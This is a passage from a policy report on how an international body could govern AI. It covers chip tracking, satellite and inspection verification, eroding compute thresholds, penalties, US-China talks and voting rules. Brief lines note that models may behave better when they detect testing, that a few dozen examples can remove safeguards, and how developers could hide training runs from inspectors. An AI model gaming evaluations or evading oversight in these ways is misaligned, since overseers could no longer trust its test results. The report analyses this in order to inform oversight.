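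*Global Shell Games* (2014) tested one of the standards more directly, through an experiment. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients and emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries, asking them to set up an anonymous company. The standards require such firms to identify their clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. Mentioning the international rules in the email made no difference. Rich countries had strongly supported those rules, but a government can pass a law to satisfy reviewers and still do little to enforce it.

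### Why aviation and shipping have the clearest records

The public can see plane crashes and oil spills, which gave researchers a way to measure failure and politicians a reason to act. Successful money laundering is hidden from the public, so the task force mostly measures whether governments have the right laws and procedures. Nuclear inspectors can measure declared uranium very precisely, but not uranium that a government hides.

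Airlines also wanted common rules. An airline could hardly fly to 50 countries with 50 different sets of maintenance rules, and a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from others too. Oil companies did not want to hire a tanker that might ruin a coast and their reputation. Banks gain less from stopping money laundering, because they pay for the checks and most of the benefit goes to others.

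International rules also depended on officials who could enforce them. The FAA can keep an airline out of the United States, and a port inspector can detain a ship. Aviation safety is weakest where regulators are weak. ICAO found that 45 percent of states could not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities attracted and kept enough qualified staff.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

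| Condition | Accident | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear measure of failure | In some uses, such as driving | Rarely | No agreed measure |
| Failures that everyone sees | Sometimes | Sometimes, but AI's part may be hidden | Mostly when a developer or victim reports them |
| Industry interest in shared rules | Fairly strong | Strong for some companies that host models | Growing, but rivalry weakens it |
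| Regulators able to act | In many industries, mainly in rich countries | Over known companies; rarely over local copies | Few, and with limited powers |

#### Accidents

AI is most like aviation in uses that a regulator already oversees. A transport agency can compare crashes per million miles in self-driving and ordinary cars. A health regulator can test how often a medical chatbot recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, and can take the product off the market.

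There is no similar measure for AI as a whole. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) reports that AI risk incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor of news reports run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention. Aviation avoids part of this problem by dividing accidents by departures. An AI body would need usage figures to do the same, and companies often keep those private.

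Many AI accidents are also hard to detect. A patient whose kidneys fail may never learn that a chatbot gave them bad advice. Independent investigators could find such cases, but only 44 percent of states have an independent authority to investigate even aircraft accidents, so a new AI body could not expect most of its members to set up good investigators quickly.

Companies that sell the same product in many countries have a strong interest in a single set of tests, so an international body could plausibly help standardize testing. If it also provided training and staff, it would probably most help countries whose regulators are willing but short of experts.

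#### Misuse

Misuse resembles money laundering because the offender tries to hide it. Police can count fraud cases, but they may not know whether a person or a model wrote the messages. A count of past disasters would be useless for the worst kinds of misuse, such as building a biological weapon, because the aim is to prevent the first one.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can, like a bank, check its customers, refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious use. Shared rules would protect it from competitors that skipped these checks, but they would do much less about open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how people can run such models on ordinary computers, outside the monitoring that cloud services allow. The paper also cites the British AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in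 minutes.

Gomes concludes that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives could push users toward places where regulators see less. International bodies have faced this problem in shipping, where strict ports can drive bad ships elsewhere, and in banking, where tighter rules can drive money into informal channels. An AI body could also repeat the task force's mistake if it scored countries on their laws against misuse. It would learn more by sending undercover testers, as Findley and his colleagues did, to check whether companies refuse dangerous requests.

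#### Loss of control

Loss of control satisfies the fewest conditions. Experts disagree about how likely it is and what would count as an early sign of it. The intrusions of 2026 were the kind of near miss that aviation learns from, but even Anthropic changed how it classified its own, so two incident databases could have recorded the same event in different categories. The failures also weren't visible to everyone, since some of the victims had missed them.

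Aviation regulators could also learn from hundreds of crashes, each of which did limited damage. An AI body might see many small incidents and still know little about the chance of a catastrophe. In this respect AI risk is closer to the risk from nuclear weapons, although the IAEA can count uranium. A body that counted AI chips would know who could train a large model, but it would not know whether the model would obey its operators.

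Frontier AI companies have an interest in common rules, but competition between them weakens that interest. Airlines also compete hard, though mostly on price and service, and a safety rule rarely puts an airline out of business.

Few national regulators can step in before a failure, since American testing is voluntary and the EU's rules may not reach models that a company uses only internally. Sharing safety methods between rivals is also hard. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An American company that taught a Chinese competitor how to monitor its agents might have to reveal a lot about how those agents work.

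## Whether an AI body could detect and punish violations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft would, and a company secretly carries one out. An AI body would have to find the run, establish who was responsible and get a government to impose a penalty. It would also have to act before anyone copied the model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and monitoring declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as treaty limits become stricter. The warning comes from a supporter of such treaties, since Barten also co-wrote the proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty.

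### Tracking chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip's serial number, and a registry could track the chip to a data center. This needs little new technology, but no such international registry exists.

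Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think better records could identify most of the remaining owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden data centers with 10,000 chips each.

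Smugglers have already moved far more chips than MIRI's draft would let an owner keep undeclared. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before US prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At 2025 prices, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or more than 300 times that limit.

The small number of suppliers will also help less if China makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Inspectors would still need access to the factories that make them.

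### Finding hidden data centers

Satellites can find a large data center without the host country's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center that used more than 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones.

The size of a site also determines how quickly its owner could break a treaty. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in MIRI's draft, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the training times would be roughly as follows:

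| Undeclared site | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on a building this small | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 chips | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 chips | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

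Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of about 10²⁶ FLOP, since exceeding it within a few months would require a site large enough to be visible from orbit. They could do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which computers in a container in a parking lot could exceed in four months.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike an office, a data center draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and cold stores. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

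Searching for smaller sites would produce many false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. If a search wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 extra sites to visit. MIRI's draft lets each country refuse any challenge inspections beyond the first 20 in a year.

All these figures are for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. An owner could hide the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

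People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, buyers and engineers, and any of them might talk. An exile group, not an inspector, exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Whistleblower laws help in countries where courts enforce them against the government, but an engineer in an authoritarian state would need a safe way to leave. Smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

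### Checking what a declared data center does

Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors must check that nobody uses them for a prohibited training run. They can watch the building that houses the chips with tamper-proof cameras and measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

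These measurements help but may not be enough to distinguish training from permitted work, such as answering users' questions. MIRI's draft would make the difference clearer by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Large-scale training requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while a small group can answer a question by itself.

A developer may also have permission for one training run and secretly carry out another. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

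1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a coded fingerprint of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the declared run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that each one matches a stage in the record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

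Random sampling means that inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a developer used a share *f* of its chips for a secret run, and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, the chance that they would find at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips were involved and inspectors checked 60, the chance of checking at least one involved chip would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. This assumes that the developer could not tamper with the fingerprints or move the chips before inspectors arrived.

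Belfield describes a simpler check that reveals nothing about the developer's work. An auditor sends a puzzle to a chip that is supposed to be idle. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run.

Most of these technical checks are not ready for use between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. China would have to trust fingerprinting software on chips that an American company designed.

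| Method | What exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | A few factories make nearly all of them | An international registry; access to Chinese factories |
| Satellite images | Reliable for openly built sites above 10 MW | Smaller and deliberately hidden sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Routine in nuclear plants | Rules to protect developers' secrets |
| Checking declared training | Published methods | Tamper-resistant chips; trials between rival states |
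| Testing models | AI safety institutes already do it | Guaranteed access to unreleased models |
| Reports from insiders | Whistleblower laws in some countries | Safe channels in the others |

A treaty could start before verification technology is ready if states switched off any chips whose use they could not explain, since inspectors can confirm that a data center has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort. The drawback is that owners could not use those chips for permitted work either. Better verification would matter mainly because it would let more chips stay on, which would make states more willing to join.

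A body could also test finished models, but a developer could hand over one model and keep a more dangerous one for itself. A model may behave better when it detects signs of testing than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

A fixed compute threshold would lose its effect even with perfect monitoring, because training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute each year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found a similar rate, with the compute needed halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Gomes also cites estimates that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but those figures are for running existing models, whereas a treaty threshold usually applies to training.

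The table shows what would happen over three years to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Under MIRI's draft, training the model would no longer be banned in the first two cases, but the developer would still need permission. In the third, the developer could train it without permission.

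Progress may now be closer to the third case. METR's *Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss* (2026) used OpenAI's data on its base models, whose error in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this speedup, so the figure can't be used directly as a rate in the table.

Better chips add to the problem because they do more work with the same electricity. Gomes cites an estimate that energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, which is a factor of 2.7 over three years. Together with the threefold annual fall in compute, a site with a given power supply could do the equivalent of

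27 × 2.7 ≈ 74

times as much after three years. Today, a hidden 1 MW site would need about three years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years of such progress, a site with the same power supply could train an equally capable model in 16 days. It would still look like a hospital from above.

A body could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to look for smaller sites, which more companies could afford. Belfield accepts that major gains in efficiency, or training spread across many locations, would make governance through chips much less attractive. The newest frontier models should stay visible for longer, since developers keep using more compute to train them. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the largest run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An AI body would therefore find it easier to identify the developers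 advancing the frontier than to stop others from matching the frontier models of three years earlier.

### Who could impose a penalty

An AI body could impose few penalties by itself. Most would need the cooperation of governments that might have other interests.

| Penalty | Who would have to act | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The body's staff or council | Council members, if publication needs their approval |
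| Loss of certification | The body's board | Enough board members to defeat the vote, or one with a veto |
| Trade restrictions | Lawmakers and customs officers in member states | Any large market that refuses to take part |
| Chip restrictions | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Any of them, for the equipment it supplies |
| UN Security Council measures | At least nine of the Council's 15 members | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
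| Domestic penalties | Regulators, prosecutors and courts in the company's country | That country's government |

Publicity is the easiest and quickest penalty to impose. It works best when others act on it, as banks do when the Financial Action Task Force lists a country. Insurers and business customers might similarly avoid a developer that had broken a safety rule. But a government that considered AI vital to its security would probably accept the embarrassment. If the evidence came from secret intelligence, the body might also be unable to publish enough of it to convince anyone.

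Loss of certification would hurt a country's economy only if it triggered the automatic trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed. But a board might hesitate to withdraw a major country's certificate if doing so would shut that country out of many markets. It would find it much easier to punish a small country.

Belfield proposes a similar rule, under which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Losing these imports would be a strong penalty for a country that depends on them, but the penalty would take time to work because the country would keep the chips it already had. It would also be useless against the United States, which controls much of the supply.

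Washington has already used much of this pressure against China for another purpose. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent argued American companies had to keep their technological lead. A threat to cut off chips deters cheating only if a country that keeps its promises can buy them, so if the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, China has little left to lose by breaking an AI agreement.

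An AI body could report violators to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did with Iran in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions later that year. It can bind every UN member, including states that never joined an AI treaty. But the United States and China, which host most frontier development, could each veto action against themselves or an ally. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Referral might therefore work against a country that the permanent members all distrusted.

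Domestic law is the only source of penalties in the table that reaches a company directly. A government can fine a developer, withdraw its license, prosecute its managers or cut the power to its data center the same day. The EU's AI Act allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Domestic courts are the only bodies in the table that could order a company to compensate a victim.

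Under domestic law, a regulator can punish a company for hiding a training run from its own government, but it won't punish a company for a run the government ordered. The other penalties exist mainly for violations a government ordered, and they are weak against the United States and China. Each of those countries would most fear that the other would stop complying too.

### The talks between the United States and China

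China's commerce ministry said on September 24, 2026, that the US and China had first discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations. Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York four days earlier. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management but considered mistrust a major obstacle.

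Trump and Xi then met in Washington. In nearly identical language, their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House, which used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence," said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council said it would be in November. Neither statement included a limit on AI development or a means of verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

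Bessent added on November 10 that he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

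An agreement to keep weapons under human control would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody outside a military command can tell whether an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button. The agreement might still have some value, since each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons.

Disputes continued alongside the talks. The United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries, and on November 16 China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, Yicai reported. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen.

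By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on November 24, suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, the United States and China have chosen promises that do little harm if the other side breaks them. If China fails to report an incident, the United States is no worse off than it was before the reporting channel existed. But a country that kept to a limit on AI training while its rival cheated could fall behind.

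### When two rivals would keep an agreement

A simple model shows what that difference depends on. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models. Each can keep the agreement or cheat. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. Zero is the value of the race without an agreement. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

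| | China keeps the agreement | China cheats undetected |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | −6, 5 |
| United States cheats undetected | 5, −6 | 0, 0 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do even better by cheating while the other complied. If nobody could detect cheating, both would cheat and end up back in the race, with a payoff of zero.

Now suppose that each country has a chance *q* of catching the other early enough to catch up. Both then return to the race, so a cheater that is caught gets zero. Cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *q*) on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Keeping it is therefore at least as good when

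5 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 3, or *q* ≥ 0.4

Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In this example, a 40 percent chance of detection is enough. Sanctions would lower the necessary chance further, to one-third if a caught cheater also lost 1 point.

A country also has to decide whether to join at all, which depends on how much it would lose if its rival cheated. Let *c* be the chance that the rival cheats. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 if the rival complies, zero if the rival cheats and is caught, and −6 if the rival gets away with it. Joining is better than racing when

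3 × (1 − *c*) − 6 × *c* × (1 − *q*) > 0

If the chance of detection is 40 percent, a country should join only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 45 percent. If detection improves to 90 percent, it can join even if it thinks the chance of cheating is as high as 83 percent. Better verification can therefore make an agreement possible between countries that do not trust each other.

The necessary chance of detection depends heavily on what each side thinks it could win. If sole possession of the most advanced AI were worth 10 points instead of 5, that chance would rise from 40 to 70 percent. Trump's view of AI as a race with only one winner implies that sole possession is worth a lot. A government that shared Scher and colleagues' fear of human extinction would value winning less than mutual restraint, so it would have no reason to cheat even if it could never be caught. Evidence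 that AI is dangerous could therefore help an agreement as much as better satellite monitoring would.

The model leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a company or military agency might cheat without the country's leaders knowing. The model includes only two countries. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China had about 15 percent. An agreement between them could initially cover roughly 90 percent of that capacity. As the compute needed for a given capability fell, more of the danger would come from the remaining 10 percent and from uncounted sites.

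An AI body would be most likely to detect the largest training runs, so a limit on those would be the easiest to maintain. A stricter limit might prevent more harm if everyone obeyed it, but each side would have more reason to suspect the other of breaking it.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies could slow AI development without waiting for their governments, but competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

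The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, not just that their leaders said similar things. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone is not enough. American law also generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for a new rule, even one that would limit competition. A public call for a treaty is therefore legally much safer than a private promise to delay a model.

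The suit could still discourage the detailed talks that a slowdown would require. To pause at the same point, companies would have to tell each other how capable their unreleased models were and when they planned to release them, the kind of sharing that worries antitrust lawyers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

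A public mandate would remove most of the antitrust risk if it had the force of law. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a certain limit, a company could obey the statute without needing an agreement with its rivals. Encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and accepted their plan to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them. A recommendation from an international body, or a commitment that a president calls "morally binding," would probably give AI companies little more protection.

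A treaty would protect AI companies from American antitrust liability once Congress had written the treaty's limits into law. Companies that operate abroad would need similar laws there, because an American statute does not bind European competition authorities. The protection would cover only what the law required, so customers could still sue if the companies used meetings about a training limit to fix prices.

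## Who would control the body and whom it would represent

A body that could order every AI developer to stop training would have power over companies, governments and people who had never heard of the treaty behind it. Its supporters could defend that power on three grounds:

- Consent of states: governments agreed to the rules and can leave.
- A fair say for those affected: people whose lives the rules change can influence them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that they can do so directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representatives.
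- Good results: the body prevents more harm than it causes.

Every state could ratify the treaty creating an oversight body, and the body could still represent some of the people affected by AI poorly. Oweke warns that AI in European border and asylum systems, where it helps assess credibility and detect lies, could lead officials to send asylum seekers back to danger. Asylum seekers would have little say in such a body, because the government entitled to speak for them may be the one they fled.

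Deserving authority is also different from having people accept it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as an audience's judgment that someone exercises power rightfully. On this view, procedures such as consultation help only if the representation is credible, ordinary people can understand the reasons for a decision, and review "has teeth." A body without its own police needs this acceptance because it depends on others to comply. But people who know little about a body may accept it even if it treats them badly.

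### A small club or every country

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a small group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries would have to stop their own frontier training or lose AI-related trade with the members.

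Nine allies could agree much faster than 193 UN members, but they would impose a ban on countries that had no part in writing it. According to the proposal, the club would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything. Countries that complied would share 10 percent of the project's equity, half divided equally and half by population.

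A universal body avoids that injustice but may never agree on anything important. The World Internet Conference cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety, even though these are voluntary.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), two professors who were involved in the UN's AI advisory body, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that every country should have a seat but that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis." They would let a coalition of willing states begin without the United States and China and grow from there. Their agency would collect evidence, support common tests and help national regulators, but it would not license every model. A coalition can do this work without anyone else's permission, though it would need much wider consent to stop a company in a country that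 had not joined.

### What surveys have found

Surveys show strong public support for regulating AI but give less evidence about who people want to do it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they would regulate AI at the "national level" or the "international level", whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the aim was safety or innovation.

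Respondents preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 percentage points, while they preferred safety to innovation by 12. The preference for international rules was clearest for warfare. It appeared in five of the seven countries surveyed, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. An international AI body would most need the consent of China and the United States.

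*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", 78 percent answered 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above." Among those who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

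Sargent and colleagues treat "None of the above" as a lack of opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. The question is also about operating AI rather than inspecting the companies that operate it. In both surveys, these questions omitted drawbacks that might change people's minds, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

Other surveys focus on trust in particular governments. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) measured how much people trust their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Southeast Asians trusted their own governments most to do this, while North Americans and Europeans were more skeptical. Someone who distrusts their own government might welcome an international body or distrust that too.

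### Who could block a decision

A body's voting rule determines who can stop it from acting. Existing organizations offer four main models:

| Rule | Example | Who could block a decision in an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly | Half the voting states, or a third on important questions |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Any country with more than 15 percent of the votes, on major decisions |
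| Reserved seats for leading states | IAEA board | 18 of 35 members, or 12 on the budget |
| Seats for employers and workers | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Just over a third of delegates, when adopting a treaty |

#### One state, one vote

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On the day the Assembly created the UN's AI panel, it also adopted an unrelated text that only the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The bloc of 134 developing countries that Oweke represented in AI negotiations has more than two-thirds of the votes, so it could pass or block anything if it stayed united.

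This rule treats states equally but not people. The 97 least populous members could form a majority with less than 5 percent of the world's population. The United States would also be unlikely to join an AI body with real power if other countries could outvote it so easily.

#### Weighted votes

The IMF gives larger economies more votes. A simple majority can approve a loan, but major decisions need 70 or 85 percent of the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the vote, so it alone can block any decision that requires 85 percent.

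If votes in an AI body were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about 75 percent, China 15 percent and all other countries together 10 percent, according to the estimate Gomes cites.

| Votes needed | Who could pass a proposal | Who could block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | The United States alone | The United States |
| 85 percent | The United States with either China or all the others | The United States |
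| 90 percent | The United States with China | The United States; China |

With an 85 percent threshold, China's 15 percent of the votes would give it no more power than the others' 10 percent would give them, because the United States could reach the threshold with either. With a 90 percent threshold, China would have a veto and the others would have no influence. A country's power can therefore differ greatly from its share of the votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research showing that the United States' power in the IMF is much greater than its vote share, and that the 85 percent rule severely limits the organization's ability to make decisions.

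Voting weights also become outdated. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, reports suggest that if the IMF applied its 2010 formula again, China's vote share would rise by over 7 percentage points, while the United States would lose about 2.5 points and its veto. But the United States can currently veto that change. In an AI body, a few years of data center construction could make the original weights badly wrong.

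Forethought's AGI club would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States or any four of its founding partners could therefore block them.

The club's model is Intelsat, which states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes its unusual way of avoiding deadlock. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days the extra share required fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could reach without Europe. A similar rule would let an AI body's smaller members delay a decision and argue about it,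 but not stop it.

#### Reserved seats

The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, its most advanced country also gets a seat. In practice this makes 13 seats, and all the member states elect the other 22. Each board member has one vote. The 13 could hold up a budget if they voted together, but none of them could alone. Under the same rules, the United States and China would be sure of seats on an AI body's board, but neither would have a veto.

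Developing countries opposed the reserved seats from the beginning. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how India warned during the 1956 negotiations that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, a major producer of nuclear raw materials, answered that there would be no agency without the producers. Egypt wanted proof from states that claimed to be leaders in atomic energy.

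The outgoing board chooses the leading states every year, which would suit a field that changes as fast as AI. Changing the number of seats is much harder. An amendment that made room for China among the reserved seats took from 1984 to 1990 to enter into force. Another, which members adopted in 1999 to expand the board, was still not in force in 2026.

#### Seats for employers and workers

Each country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a new labor treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Employers have a quarter of the votes, so they can block a treaty if just over a sixth of government delegates join them. Employers can also obstruct work that depends on consensus, as they did in 2012 when they stopped the conference's review of individual countries' records in a dispute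 over the right to strike.

An AI body could give each country one seat for companies and another for people whom AI affects, such as patients or workers. But most countries have no frontier developer, so their company delegates might come from banks or hospitals that buy AI. Those delegates might want stricter rules for developers than governments do.

#### Combining the rules

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides its council into chambers of states with similar interests, and a majority in any chamber can block a major decision. An AI body could have chambers for countries that build frontier models, countries that supply chips and countries that mainly use AI. Each group could then block major decisions that would harm it, but the body would deadlock more often.

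*Voting Rules in International Organizations* concludes that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make decisions efficiently while protecting every member's legitimate interests. The paper suggests quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total cost rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. A small country could spend heavily on the few issues it cared about most. However, the idea may be too new for states to adopt, according to the paper.

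### What countries that only use AI want

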